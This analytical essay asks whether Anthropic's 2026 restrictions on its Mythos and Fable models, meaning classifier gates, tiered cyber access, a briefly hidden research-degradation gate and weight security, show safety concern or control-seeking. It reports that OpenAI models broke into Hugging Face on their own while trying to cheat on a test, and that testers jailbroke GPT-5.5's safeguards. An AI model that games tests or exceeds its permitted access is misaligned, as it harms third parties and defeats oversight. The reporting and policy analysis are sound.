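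Anthropic set up a public ledger in May so that people could later check its findings. Garrity, whose employer VulnCheck sells data on software flaws, found in *State of Exploitation 1H-2026* (Garrity, 2026) that Anthropic had added nothing to the ledger by 28 July, although more than 150 findings had passed their disclosure deadlines. The first update came in September. In *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In* (Garrity, 2026), Garrity counted 202 fixed flaws in the ledger, while Anthropic's dashboard listed 421. The forum post *Anthropic did not publish a “risk discussion” of Mythos when required* makes a separate complaint that Anthropic missed a disclosure required by its own safety policy.

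Late and inconsistent records depart from the baseline because they make it harder to tell whether the hazard is falling. They are weaker evidence about motive, since an overloaded team would produce them too, and Anthropic had said in May that human review was the bottleneck. That month, Anthropic also loosened confidentiality agreements that had limited what partners could tell outsiders, letting them share findings with other companies and the public. Anthropic said the partners had asked for the original restrictions.

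Anthropic's forecast about its rivals sets an informal limit on the delay. On 2 June the company expected many other AI companies to have models of Mythos's class within 6 to 12 months, or between December 2026 and June 2027. At least one rival got close sooner. According to Epoch AI, two OpenAI models broke into the AI platform Hugging Face on their own in July while trying to cheat on a test, using at least three previously unknown flaws. By November, Anthropic's page for *Claude Mythos 5.2* listed a specialised OpenAI model, GPT-6 Cyber, at 61% on a cybersecurity test where Mythos 5.1 had scored 61.7% and Mythos 5.2 76.3%. The comparison is rough because the OpenAI and Anthropic models faced different tasks.

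The first rival appeared, if anything, sooner than the forecast predicted. It is too early to say whether the forecast was right about "many" companies or about models without safeguards. If such models become common by June 2027, keeping the unblocked Mythos from ordinary defenders will protect very little, and a sincere Anthropic should loosen its vetting a lot. Tightening it instead would be much stronger evidence of control-seeking than anything Anthropic did in April.

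### Commercial explanations and their predictions

Observers have offered several commercial explanations for Anthropic's restriction of Mythos. Each implies something about when the company would widen access, so comparing them with the timeline is a rough test.

One possible reason for a restriction is a shortage of computing power. A large model is expensive to run, and a company without enough chips might present rationing as caution. When the May update appeared, a commenter in louiereederson's forum thread *Project Glasswing* wondered whether Mythos would happen to become safe once Anthropic had the capacity it was buying from SpaceX. If a shortage is the reason, general release should follow soon after new capacity arrives, and the rationing should apply to every kind of request.

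The release came 18 days later, and computing power was clearly short, as Anthropic itself said. It included Fable 5 in its subscriptions only until 22 June, after which subscribers would have to pay by use until Anthropic had more capacity. But a shortage does not explain why Anthropic kept blocking particular subjects. Fable's safeguards sent requests about cybersecurity or biology to an older model in fewer than 5% of sessions, which would save little computing power. The shortage explains the subscription limits well and may have influenced the June date, but it cannot explain why Mythos itself stayed restricted afterwards.

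Another explanation is that Anthropic wanted to stop competitors from *distilling* Mythos, that is, from training their own models on its answers. Thompson writes in Stratechery that OpenAI and Anthropic have together lost tens of billions of dollars building leading models, which open-source developers, mostly in China, then distil into cheap substitutes. A company worried about this would keep its best model's answers private while the model was ahead, or until it could detect distillation.

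Anthropic replies that distillation is also a safety problem. It says it has caught large-scale attempts in authoritarian countries to copy its models' abilities, and that whoever succeeds could release the result without safeguards. This is plausible, and preventing distillation also protects Anthropic's revenue. The simple version of the prediction failed, because Anthropic put Fable 5 on general sale while describing it as ahead of other leading models on nearly all its tests. The version about detection did better, because Fable 5 came with a system that looks for distillation and sends suspicious requests to the older model. But the safety explanation also predicted a release as soon as safeguards were ready, so the timing doesn't show which explanation is right.

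Limited access could also have been a way of selling to large firms, which might pay extra for something their competitors lacked. If so, one would expect high prices, and exclusivity for as long as it stayed profitable. Mythos Preview was expensive at first. Once a partner had used up its free credits, it cost $25 per million tokens (pieces of text) of input and $125 per million of output. But in June Anthropic priced both Fable 5 and Mythos 5 at $10 and $50, and it later offered Mythos 5.2 from $8 and $40. Anthropic also said that the public model performed about as well as the restricted one in more than 95% of sessions.

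Anthropic could also point to the free credits and to another $35 million in credits for open-source security, which it announced in August. But large customers did get some advantages. Anthropic opened its Mythos-powered code scans to enterprise-plan customers and invited security vendors to build the model into their products (*Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders*, 2026). Selling to businesses probably influenced how Anthropic widened access more than it influenced the decision to restrict it.

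The most cynical explanation is that the warnings were advertising. Schneier called Glasswing "a fantastic PR move", and an industry insider told the Washington Examiner, in *Security expert* (2026), that Anthropic was using hype about danger to corner the market. A loud warning was followed fairly soon by a product launch, as one would expect if this were true. TechTrenches dates Anthropic's filing for a stock market listing to 1 June, eight days before Fable went on sale, so the company had an unusually strong reason to look successful that week. But a developer with a real hazard and good safeguards could have released on the same day. The advertising explanation also assumes that the danger was mostly invented, which is hard to reconcile with Mozilla's results or the UK institute's tests.

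Thompson's account in Stratechery is more interesting than the single-motive ones because it includes predictions about what Anthropic would do after June. Thompson argues that AI companies need to own the relationship with the user, since a model that customers can easily swap for another earns little. That gives them a reason to replace other companies' software with their own products. Thompson expected Anthropic to offer its models' abilities increasingly through task-specific products, to restrict its API (the interface other companies' programs use to access the model), and to justify both on safety grounds.

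The first half of that prediction has largely come true. Since August, many customers have had access to Mythos only through tools that return a patch or an alert. Anthropic says this is because a malicious user cannot steer a model they cannot prompt. That is correct, but the restriction also suits a company that wants to sell finished products. The second half has not come true so far. Anthropic still sells Fable through the API, and in October it let more security teams apply to use Mythos directly (Anthropic, *Expanding the Cyber Verification Program*, 2026).

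With Fable 5, Anthropic began keeping all customer traffic for 30 days, even for businesses it had previously promised no retention. It said it needed the records to catch complex attacks and would not train models on them. Thompson also noted that no outside safeguard, such as storage with a third party, enforced this, and suspected that Anthropic would start training on the data if customers accepted the change. By November, Anthropic had instead moved slightly toward holding less customer data. It was preparing a system to run its safety checks on records that stay with the customer, and some vetted security customers who already had a no-retention agreement could keep it for Mythos 5.2.

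## Setting the baseline for capability gating

Fable 5 and Mythos 5 have the same weights. They differ in which requests Anthropic blocks, according to the company's *System Card* (2026), which describes its tests of both models. To judge a gate like this, an observer has to look at what the developer blocks and whom it exempts.

### Classifiers and paired models

The blocks come from *classifiers*, separate AI systems that detect risky requests and stop the main model from answering them. Fable's cybersecurity gate has two stages. First, a probe screens all traffic by examining the numbers inside the model as it processes a request. Anything suspicious then goes to a second language model, and the gate uses the combined output of the probe and this model to determine whether to block the conversation. Anthropic trained the second model on examples of forbidden exchanges and on attacks generated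 by its automated testers. It gave extra weight to long tasks that an AI carries out by itself, because these make widespread abuse possible.

In Anthropic's apps, a block triggers the visible switch to Opus 4.8. API developers get a refusal that names the category, unless they have opted in to the same switch.

In Anthropic's own tests, the cyber gate mostly worked, but it also interrupted harmless work. On ExploitBench, where a model tries to build working attacks on known flaws in the Chrome browser's JavaScript engine, the classifiers flagged 407 of 410 attempts, though only after 27 turns on average. On Terminal-Bench 2.1, which tests practical coding at the command line, about a fifth of Fable's attempts triggered a refusal, after which Opus 4.8 took over the rest of the task. Fable scored 84.3%, compared with 88% for Mythos.

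OpenAI built a similar ladder for its model GPT-5.5, which it describes in *Scaling Trusted Access for Cyber with GPT‑5.5 and GPT‑5.5‑Cyber* (OpenAI, 2026). The post gives examples of what each level will do:

- The ordinary GPT-5.5 refuses to write an exploit for a published flaw, and offers to help find out whether a system is exposed to it.
- Vetted defenders in the Trusted Access for Cyber programme get the exploit, together with notes on fixing the flaw. If they ask the model to try it on a live machine, it refuses.
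- GPT-5.5-Cyber, a preview for people who secure critical infrastructure, runs the attack. It is for authorised tests only, with stronger checks on the user.

OpenAI says it trained GPT-5.5-Cyber mainly to be more permissive, not to be much more capable than GPT-5.5. Vetted users therefore get permission to use abilities the public model already has. OpenAI also has a trusted-access programme for biology, built around a model called GPT-Rosalind.

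### What a sincere gate would look like

If a developer gates a model because it fears misuse, its restrictions should match the hazard. It should block requests that would help someone do serious harm, and any related requests it blocks should be mistakes that it is trying to reduce. It should admit people who need the blocked ability for legitimate work and can keep it secure, even if they are of no use to the developer. It should also vet users more carefully where the possible harm is greater. For example, someone who wants to write an attack on a power grid should face more vetting than someone who wants to analyse a virus that has already infected a laptop.

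A developer seeking control would instead restrict access to serve its own interests. It would block capabilities its rivals need, give its allies access, and keep the restrictions just as tight when the danger fell.

A company can be sincere about safety and still make a gate much too broad. In June, Fable's gate caught most requests about biology and chemistry, and Anthropic called such safeguards "overly broad". But Anthropic also had some alarming test results. In one exercise, six biologists, each paired with an expert in using AI, had 16 hours to design a defence against an engineered crop disease. Three of the biologists were specialists in plant disease. Two of the three non-specialist teams beat all three specialist teams, which suggests that the model had made up for the missing expertise.

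Anthropic concluded that Mythos 5 fell short of its threshold for helping to create novel biological and chemical weapons, but found this judgement much less clear than for earlier models. A developer with that much doubt and a new classifier could easily block too much without seeking power. Anthropic later defended the choice in a post on its biology safeguards, arguing that misuse could be catastrophic.

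How the breadth of the restrictions changes afterwards is more informative. Anthropic said in June that it wanted to narrow the gates as soon as it could. According to its report on Fable 5.1, ordinary users could by then look for vulnerabilities in source code, though the other risky requests stayed blocked. A sincere developer would move in this direction, and the change gave the public something that had been useful mainly to vetted users.

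Anthropic also planned to grant vetted users access by subject. Its biology programme would lift the biology and chemistry blocks but keep the cyber ones. A developer worried about misuse has good reason to separate the two, because a cancer researcher doesn't need help breaking into networks. There would be less reason to do so if the developer were simply giving privileges to favoured partners.

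### The October tiers

In July 2026, Anthropic's programme for security professionals offered only its Opus and Sonnet models, at a single level of access. In October it added Mythos and divided the programme into three tiers. Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* page sets out the terms:

| | Defense Access | Red Team Access | Specialized Access |
|---|---|---|---|
| What it allows | Incident response, malware analysis, confirming vulnerabilities | Authorised break-in tests, writing exploits and attack tools | Authorised attacks on critical systems such as power grids; research into the most severe techniques |
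| Who may apply | Organisations and individuals | Organisations | Organisations |
| Number of users | No default limit | Up to 75 | Up to 25 |
| Target time for a decision | Two days | Two weeks | None |

Some uses are off limits in every tier, among them extortion, election interference and the mass destruction of data.

An individual needs a paid plan and government photo ID to apply for Defense Access. An organisation must confirm that its staff log in with more than a password and that it replaces its API keys every week. For Red Team Access, it must also run background checks on its staff, control the devices they use, limit outgoing network traffic and show that attacking systems is its real line of work. A testing firm can prove this with a recognised accreditation or a recent public credit for finding a flaw. A smaller firm without either can offer a year-old business registration,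 public information about its services, two certified testers and a recent report or client reference.

Applicants for Specialized Access must show that they have authority to test critical systems and must list what they cannot do with Red Team Access. Running critical infrastructure is not enough by itself.

The checks get stricter and fewer people can take part as the permitted work becomes more dangerous, which is close to what one would expect if the restrictions were based on the hazard. There is also a route for small firms, which a gate meant to favour large customers would hardly need. Anthropic tells rejected applicants that they can try again after seven days, and those who qualify for a lower tier can use it while they wait.

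Some features match the hazard less closely. According to an October version of Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* page, existing Glasswing members moved to the top tier without new approval for current models, while a newcomer doing the same work faced an in-depth review. Anthropic had already vetted the members and given them an equally dangerous model, so convenience is enough to explain the difference. But the early partners still kept an advantage based on when they joined, which is unrelated to the risk they pose.

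The US government helps Anthropic review every application for the top tier. It may well know better than a software company who has authority to attack a power grid. But its role also gives it a say in which tools a foreign grid operator can use to defend itself.

The October version also listed reasons why Anthropic might turn an organisation down, including laws that could force the organisation to hand over its access and a customer base made up mainly of military, intelligence or police agencies. The second reason is mildly reassuring, because a company that hoped to trade access for political favour would be more likely to welcome those customers than to treat them with extra caution. By December the list was no longer on the page. Its removal may just be a by-product of a rewrite, but refused applicants now have fewer published criteria to cite when they contest a decision.

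Anthropic is also cautious about letting security firms pass Mythos on to their clients. In October a firm could apply to have its staff use the model for a client, as long as the client saw only the finished work. By December it could also apply to sell a defensive product built on the model, but not one that let customers prompt the model or see its raw output. The safety reason is clear enough, since Anthropic has not vetted the firms' clients. The rule also limits what other firms can sell in competition with Anthropic's own security tools. Anthropic did at least widen access between October and December.

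The programme's written rules are close to the baseline, and commercial interest and administrative convenience explain most of the exceptions. But a company seeking control could have written much the same rules and applied them selectively. Figures on who applied and whom Anthropic refused would be a better test of control-seeking than the criteria.

### GPT-5.5 and Mythos Preview

Tests by the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) in spring 2026 allow a rough comparison of two equally dangerous models: Mythos Preview, which Anthropic had restricted, and GPT-5.5, which OpenAI sold to the public with safeguards.

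In April, AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reported that Mythos Preview solved 73% of the institute's expert-level hacking tasks. It was also the first model to finish "The Last Ones", a simulated 32-step attack on a company network, which it did in 3 of 10 attempts. AISI thinks the attack would take a human expert about 20 hours. The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests* reports that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored within the margin of error of Mythos Preview on the institute's expert tasks. Later tests separated the two models somewhat.

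| Test | Mythos Preview (restricted) | GPT-5.5 (on general sale) |
|---|---|---|
| Expert-level tasks | 68.6% | 71.4% |
| "The Last Ones", first results | 3 of 10 | 2 of 10 |
| "The Last Ones", later results | 6 of 10 | 3 of 10 |
| "Cooling Tower", an attack on an industrial control system | 3 of 10 | Not completed |
| ExploitBench, share of steps achieved | 69% | 34% |

Mythos Preview scored 68.6% in the comparison with GPT-5.5, but 73% in AISI's earlier figure. The gap between those two scores is larger than the gap between the two models, so their ranking on expert tasks means very little.

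AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports the later results, which used a newer version of Mythos Preview. Six successes against three is weak evidence of a lead, because with nine successes in twenty attempts, two equally good models would differ by at least three about 37% of the time. The Cooling Tower and ExploitBench results are better evidence that Mythos Preview was ahead. The ExploitBench scores come from Anthropic's System Card, so on that test the restricted model's own developer is reporting that it was more dangerous. Overall, the models were close on some tests and not on others.

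The comparison does show that roughly this level of danger didn't force a developer to withhold a whole model from the public, since at least one company thought it could sell such a model with safeguards. The danger therefore doesn't fully explain what Anthropic did. Anthropic also needs to say why it thought safeguards wouldn't be enough.

This makes the restriction slightly stronger evidence of control-seeking. The earlier example assumed that 80% of sincere developers would restrict a dangerous model. If only half would, the likelihood ratio rises from 1.19 to 1.9, and a restriction raises the probability of control-seeking from 5% to 9% instead of 5.9%. A single release by a competitor can't establish that the true figure is 50%, and OpenAI's decision counts only if OpenAI was itself acting out of concern for safety. It may have been more willing to take risks or more in need of revenue.

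GPT-5.5's safeguards give a specific reason to doubt that OpenAI's choice was the sincere baseline. According to The Decoder, AISI's testers took six hours to find a universal jailbreak that got the model to answer every malicious cyber request OpenAI had flagged. OpenAI then updated its defences, but a configuration problem prevented AISI from confirming that the final version worked. In June, Anthropic was still saying that no developer it knew of had strong enough safeguards. The jailbreak gives that claim some support, although the claim also served Anthropic's interests.

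Anthropic restricted Mythos Preview on 7 April, when the public could not get a similar model elsewhere. OpenAI released GPT-5.5 about two weeks later. Comparing the two models therefore gives weak evidence about the original decision and somewhat better evidence about May, when Anthropic kept the restriction even though a near-equivalent was on sale. The Decoder suggested that Anthropic might have been too cautious, or short of computing power.

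The two companies also differed less than the labels "public" and "restricted" suggest. OpenAI reserved the most permissive version of GPT-5.5 for vetted defenders. *OpenAI makes its Mythos rival more widely available to cyber defenders* (Axios, 2026) cites a source who said this version was roughly on par with Mythos. In June, Anthropic adopted a similar arrangement with Fable and Mythos. Both companies thus withheld the unblocked capabilities from most people, and their main disagreement in the spring was over whether the gating was good enough to sell the rest.

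If Anthropic had wanted to keep Mythos for itself and a few partners, it would have had little reason to follow OpenAI. The move is consistent with Anthropic having waited for better safeguards, but also with it responding to a rival that was selling what it was holding back.

### Gates on AI research

The cyber and biology gates protect third parties from the user. Fable also has a gate against requests that would help someone build frontier AI, and the people it stops include Anthropic's competitors.

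Konwinski objected to the first version of this gate, which was silent. The programmer Simon Willison (2026) reproduced the passage describing it from the original 319-page system card on 10 June, the day after the launch. When a user appeared to be doing frontier work, such as designing AI chips or working on the systems that train large models, Fable would still answer but give less effective help, and the user would not be told. Anthropic could do this by altering the user's prompt, shifting the model's internal numbers in a chosen direction, or slightly retraining the model. Anthropic estimated that this would affect about 0.03% of traffic, concentrated in fewer than 0.1% of organisations.

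Researchers objected at once. In Interconnects' *Claude Fable 5 and new AI safety fables*, Nathan Lambert, who builds open models, accepted that Anthropic was entitled to its visible cyber and biology gates, even if they were frustrating. But he said Anthropic was misleading users with its hidden gate on AI research, and asked why it hadn't used an ordinary classifier there too. He thought the different treatment looked much more like Anthropic protecting its competitive position than like safety. He also said he could no longer trust the best available model in his own field.

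On 11 June, Anthropic reversed the policy. It apologised and told Wired that it had "made the wrong tradeoff", according to Engadget's *Anthropic backtracks on policy that 'sabotaged' researchers' work*. Requests that set off the gate now go to an Opus model with a notice, as with the other gates. Lambert credited the company with acting quickly but thought the damage to trust remained. In a follow-up post, Willison (2026) welcomed the change but said it would be much better to drop this category of refusals altogether.

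Anthropic's safety argument is that AI models can now speed up AI development, so other developers might use Claude to build equally powerful systems without equally strong safeguards. Anthropic's terms of service already banned using Claude to develop competing models, but the developers it most wanted to stop were also the most willing to ignore the ban, so it added a technical barrier.

The System Card also argues that a misaligned model, one that pursues aims its developers did not intend, could do a lot of damage if another frontier developer relied on it for research. Discouraging that use reduces the risk, although Anthropic rated the overall risk from misalignment as very low.

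Secretly weakening answers has one advantage over blocking requests openly, which is that a determined user can learn from a visible block which requests to reword. But that applies equally to someone planning a cyberattack, and Anthropic chose visible blocks for cyber requests. Hidden degradation also harms people whom the classifier flags by mistake, since they may build on bad answers without knowing it. It also keeps outsiders from checking the gate. Users posted examples of wrongly blocked biology and cyber requests on launch day, which they could do only because the blocks were visible.

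The simpler, competitive argument is that Anthropic's own staff use Mythos 5 in their AI work, while the gate makes that help harder for rivals to get. A section heading in the revised System Card calls the gate's first version "competitive use safeguards". The gate affects very little traffic, but that traffic comes from the people best placed to build an alternative. A gate on AI research could also help one developer pull ahead of the rest, which is one of the routes to exclusive access that Forethought describes.

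The evidence of a hazard is weaker for this gate than for the cyber gate. Outside testers had shown that Mythos-class models could carry out attacks. For AI research, Anthropic itself found that Mythos 5 did not seem close to replacing the company's research scientists and had not produced a sustained doubling in the pace of its progress. METR, an independent evaluator, reached consistent conclusions. Anthropic also said it was unsure how severe the risk of speeding up other developers was. Its case for the gate therefore relied more on what later models might do than on what Mythos 5 could do.

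Anthropic's choice of whom to admit is harder to explain. At launch it announced trusted-access plans for cybersecurity and biology, but none for AI development. Yet it said it feared developers without safeguards as good as its own, and some developers might be able to show that theirs are as good. The ban on building competing models makes no exception for them.

This gate is more like restricting the harmless model in the earlier example than restricting the dangerous one, so it is stronger evidence about motive. The most likely motive in the harmless case was commercial, and it probably is here too. Control-seeking is also more plausible here than it was for the cyber gate, especially in the form Thompson described, where a developer sincerely believes that nobody else should build the technology.

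Other facts are evidence against control-seeking. Anthropic disclosed the hidden gate itself, although deep in a long document, and a company trying to hold rivals back in secret could have said nothing. Rivals also had other strong models, including GPT-5.5, so the gate didn't give Anthropic anything close to exclusive use of AI for research.

The reversal is only weak evidence of good faith because Anthropic gave up little by making it. The restriction still blocks users, although they now learn when it does. A trusted-access route for AI developers with strong safeguards would require the company to give up much more, since some of those admitted would be its direct competitors. It would also fit the stated reason far better than a blanket ban.

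## Setting the baseline for weight security

Capability gates limit what people can do with a model on the developer's servers, and weight security protects the model file itself. Someone who stole the file could remove most of the model's safeguards, as Google DeepMind (2025) pointed out, and so get past every gate. A developer that fears misuse therefore has good reason to let very few people hold the file. But people can use a model without holding the file, and most of the restrictions that matter to outsiders concern use.

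### RAND's five levels

Discussions of weight security usually rely on a scale from RAND, a US research organisation. RAND (2024) interviewed 32 experts, including government security specialists and staff at frontier AI companies, and listed 38 ways to steal weights, from exploiting unpatched software to bribery and armed break-ins. It defined five security levels (SLs), designed to withstand increasingly capable attackers.

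| Level | Attackers it should stop | Examples of what it adds |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs | Access controls and an access log |
| SL2 | Professional hackers making opportunistic attacks | Weights kept only on servers; records of all sensitive interactions |
| SL3 | Crime syndicates, industrial spies and the company's own insiders | Fewer people with access to the weights; software that makes copying hard |
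| SL4 | Most operations by leading state hackers | Isolated storage; hardware limits on how fast data can leave; vetting of investors |
| SL5 | Top-priority operations by the most capable states | A completely isolated network; supervised access for everyone |

Each security level (SL) includes all the requirements of the levels below it. In 2024, RAND thought that no company could yet reach SL5 and that reaching it would probably require help from national security agencies.

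RAND focused on the weights because stealing them spares an attacker the cost of training a model. It cited estimates of $78 million to train OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra. Running a stolen model would have cost less than half a cent per thousand tokens.

The experts mostly agreed about the lower levels and disagreed about the higher ones, especially about how many employees should have access to the weights. Some insisted that weights cannot be secure unless that number falls to the low tens, while others thought such a cut unnecessary or unworkable. A developer that gives only twenty people access is therefore following advice that some specialists would give any company, and we can infer almost nothing about its motives from the small number.

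### What developers commit to

METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) found commitments to weight security in 11 of the 12 policies that AI developers had published, but these commitments are less demanding than RAND's top security levels.

The July 2026 version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* commits the company to maintaining or improving its existing protections, which it calls ASL-3. The policy says more dangerous models, such as ones that could replace the scarce experts needed to develop new biological weapons, would probably need security close to SL4. Anthropic recommends this level for the whole industry but does not promise to meet it alone. GovAI, an AI governance research group, explains in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* that Anthropic used to promise to pause if it could not put the required protections in place. Anthropic now argues that some commitments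 make sense only if other companies match them.

Anthropic is working on stronger measures than it promises. In May 2026 it doubted that isolated networks would be feasible within one to two years. By October, according to its *Frontier Safety Roadmap*, Anthropic had built prototypes of its main workflows under extreme security and planned to run some models in isolated environments soon.

For models with dangerous potential for misuse, Google DeepMind has set a security standard between two of RAND's levels. The newsletter analysis *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1* describes this standard, "Security Level 2+", as SL2 plus protection against insiders and well-resourced non-state attackers. Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) also lets the company accept a lower level if that matches what others apply to similar models, or if the company judges that the benefits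 of publishing the weights outweigh the risks.

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (April 2025) requires safeguards even during development once a model reaches the "Critical" danger threshold. The forum post *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* notes that OpenAI had not yet specified those safeguards. In August 2026, OpenAI said it was rewriting the framework because its models were approaching or reaching the critical thresholds, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026).

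Outsiders cannot easily tell how well developers actually protect their weights. The speaker in *Security*, an undated talk published by the research organisation FAR.AI, guessed that most frontier developers were finishing SL2 and moving into SL3.

These commitments can be used to test whether a developer's stated reason for restricting access is consistent with its own security. A developer might say it must keep outsiders away from a model because of the threat from foreign spies. If its security could not stop those spies, and it has no plan to change that, the threat probably isn't the real reason for the restriction.

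### Holding a model and using one

RAND distinguishes between holding a model and using it, even for a company's own staff. Most work with a model does not require reading the weights, so a company can route that work through software that runs the model but makes the weights hard to copy. RAND's study covers only the theft, copying or imitation of weights, not the misuse of legitimate interfaces, though RAND considers guarding against that misuse another important part of AI security.

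The distinction is not exact. RAND counts *model extraction* (reconstructing a model from its responses) and distillation among the ways to steal a model's abilities, so it recommends limiting how many requests one account can make, starting at SL3. Slowing the flow of data also makes it harder to steal the file itself. At one megabyte per second, a thief would need more than eleven days to copy one terabyte, and frontier weights take up terabytes. RAND's experts argued heatedly about whether such limits work and whether they would ruin legitimate use. Even if they work, that would justify caps on volume, which would apply equally to the company's friends and critics.

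| Restriction | Does weight security explain it? |
|---|---|
| Only a few employees can read or copy the weights | Yes |
| Customers cannot run the model on their own computers | Yes, because they would hold a copy |
| Each account has a limited number of requests | Partly, because enough answers can help someone imitate the model |
| The model refuses certain subjects | No, this needs a reason based on misuse |
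| Staff use a model for months before the public can | No, unless the public servers are less secure |
| Outside evaluators cannot test the model on the developer's own servers | No |
| Executives use the model without leaving a record | No, good security points the other way |

Refusing outside evaluators probably sounds the most like a security measure. *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes three depths of access. With black-box access, evaluators send prompts and read the answers. Grey-box access adds some internal information, such as the probabilities a model assigns to possible next words. White-box access lets evaluators inspect the model's full inner workings and retrain it. Evaluators can do some of the deeper work through an interface, without receiving the weights.

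Deeper access carries risks. Word probabilities can reveal a model's size and design, and an evaluator could misuse a version that never refuses. Charnock and colleagues think companies can manage most of these risks by giving evaluators temporary accounts with minimal permissions and recording what they do. But some of the more advanced tools for secure access are still too slow and cumbersome for large-scale use, and supervising evaluators takes staff time.

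Security can therefore justify strict conditions, and perhaps a refusal of white-box access, but not a refusal of all testing. OpenAI planned outside testing of its Astra model even while preparing for critical cyber capabilities, and said it would give its testing partners recommended security controls for the riskier work.

A more common problem is lack of time. Charnock and colleagues report that the UK's AI Security Institute and Apollo Research, an independent evaluator, had less than a week to test Claude Sonnet 4.5. A short deadline does not protect the weights and most likely comes from a company's release schedule, so it is better evidence of commercial pressure than of control-seeking.

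### Security against the people in charge

Weight security also protects against misuse by a company's own leaders. An executive who wanted to give a model a hidden loyalty would have to tamper with its training or its weights, and one who wanted a private hacking tool would have to run the model unobserved. Good security makes both harder, which is why Forethought recommends it in its report on AI-enabled coups.

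Several current measures would help. RAND recommends that, at SL3, sensitive interactions with the weights require more than one person's approval. Google DeepMind's security measures cover unauthorised changes to weights as well as theft. Anthropic aims by January 2027 to keep central records of all its critical AI development and have AI systems search them for suspicious behaviour by insiders. It has also built a prototype that checks whether a model's output comes from a particular set of weights, which should make it harder to swap in an altered model unnoticed.

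These measures do less to constrain a company's leaders. Once AI can automate research, Anthropic's policy calls for controls that stop even the chief executive from getting around the rules on internal use, but this too is a recommendation for the industry rather than a firm promise by Anthropic. Google DeepMind requires its safeguards against misuse only for external deployment, although it also requires safeguards for risky internal uses of models that can automate AI research. Neither gap is much evidence of a bad motive, since staff sometimes need a model without its usual refusals, if only to test how dangerous it is.

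Unrecorded use is harder to excuse. RAND recommends an access log even at SL1, and at SL3 it advises against model interactions that bypass monitoring. A developer that watches its engineers closely but exempts its chief executive fails to monitor the person best placed to misuse the model. That exemption is therefore better evidence of control-seeking than physical security measures, however strict.

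Even good security leaves some people in charge of the system. They decide who gets an account, and they can use the model before anyone else. Security can also make their lead last longer by stopping rivals from catching up through theft.

### How far ahead insiders are

*Model access for third-parties*, a forum post from mid-2026, estimates that public models will probably lag three to six months behind the best internal ones. Earlier gaps mattered little because successive models differed only slightly and outsiders usually caught up within weeks.

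Like Forethought, the post predicts that the same delay will matter more if progress speeds up. It illustrates this with a scenario based on the AI Futures model, a forecast of AI development. In June 2028, the best internal model makes software research 2.8 times faster, while a model three months older makes it about twice as fast. By May 2029, the speedups are 1,700 times and 84 times. With a three-month delay, the insiders' advantage over outsiders therefore grows from 1.4 times to about 20 times. With a six-month delay, it grows from about 1.9 times to nearly 190 times.

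The post's author says some of these figures are guesses and expects them to overstate the gap, since AI often speeds up outsiders' work less than it speeds up software research. The scenario also assumes an extremely fast takeoff, but a milder acceleration would still widen the gap, more slowly.

The post lists five causes of the gap: developers may withhold their best models entirely, release them late, block some of their abilities, make heavy use too expensive, or not share the tools for adapting them. None of these is mainly a way to protect the weights. The author considered non-release the most serious and gave about a 10% chance that Mythos-level models would be the last that almost anyone could buy. Anthropic has since kept selling new models, including Fable 5.2 in November.

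The author proposes that outside safety researchers get the same models as employees. These researchers would include evaluators, academic laboratories and groups working on defences against cyberattacks and pandemics. They would use the models through the developer's servers, so the proposal is compatible with strict weight security. A commenter adds that most good safety researchers will probably be outside whichever company is ahead, and that even those inside it could lose access as access is limited to fewer people. More accounts create more chances for theft and misuse, but the commenter thinks the risk need not rise much if outsiders number, say, a fifth of the employees who have access.

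The proposal would help safety research more than it would help the balance of power. It would extend access from one company to a set of organisations that the company might choose itself. The author accepts that public access would do more to counter concentrated power but leaves that question aside.

Evaluators' access to frontier models was uneven in mid-2026. Commenters on the post noted that METR had tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol without its safeguards, while Apollo had no version of Fable without the blocks on AI research. Someone involved in METR's evaluations could not say what access METR had to Fable. Such confidentiality makes it hard for outsiders to tell whether a developer has refused evaluators access. Anthropic's later decision to embed evaluators in the company should help.

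### The dispute over publishing weights

The only restriction that weight security always involves is not publishing the weights. As RAND notes, guarding a copy of a file is pointless if anyone can download it. Whether developers should publish weights became a public dispute in July 2026, after reports that the Trump administration might ban Chinese open-weight models.

On 24 July a group of companies published an open letter, *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (Microsoft, 2026), urging Washington to avoid premature restrictions on open-weight models. The first 25 signatories included Nvidia, Microsoft, Meta and IBM. None of the 25 sold access to a closed frontier model, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia and 24 other companies sign open-weights letter*. OpenAI and Google were not among them but signed within days. By 2 August the letter had 235 signatories (Willison, *Open letters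 about AI development*, 2026). Anthropic was the only frontier developer that declined to sign, according to Axios' *Anthropic's lonely island* (2026).

The signatories argue that open weights increase competition and free customers from dependence on one supplier. They admit that a developer loses control of weights once it publishes them, and that modified copies are hard to trace. But they think defenders need models as capable as the attackers', and that more people studying a model will find more of its flaws. They also think that relying on a few closed models creates single points of failure.

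Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, replied that the company had never advocated a ban on open-weight models, and called those without dangerous capabilities a public good. He objected to the letter's confidence that openness helps safety. He gave the example of biology, where an attacker might quickly turn a virus into a weapon with widely available materials, while a defence would take years. Amodei wanted mandatory safety tests for all sufficiently capable models, open and closed, and a crackdown on industrial-scale distillation.

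Critics saw a business motive. One, quoted by The Next Web, said open weights compete with Anthropic's "corporate economic strategy". The technology writer Mike Masnick (2026), in *Anthropic Says It's Against A Ban On Open Weight Models*, called the alarm about distillation ridiculous and compared the practice to learning from other people's work. Anthropic does have an obvious interest in limiting distillation, but the other side has interests too. Axios' *Big Tech lines up in support of open-weight AI* (2026) points out that Nvidia gains from every extra model that creates demand for its AI chips.

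The signatures are weak evidence of who wants exclusive control, because signing the letter did not commit a company to publishing anything. Google and OpenAI signed it and still keep the weights of their leading models private, as Anthropic does. Masnick thinks the two changed their minds because news coverage had come to focus on their absence. If so, their signatures are better evidence of concern for their reputations than of a commitment to openness.

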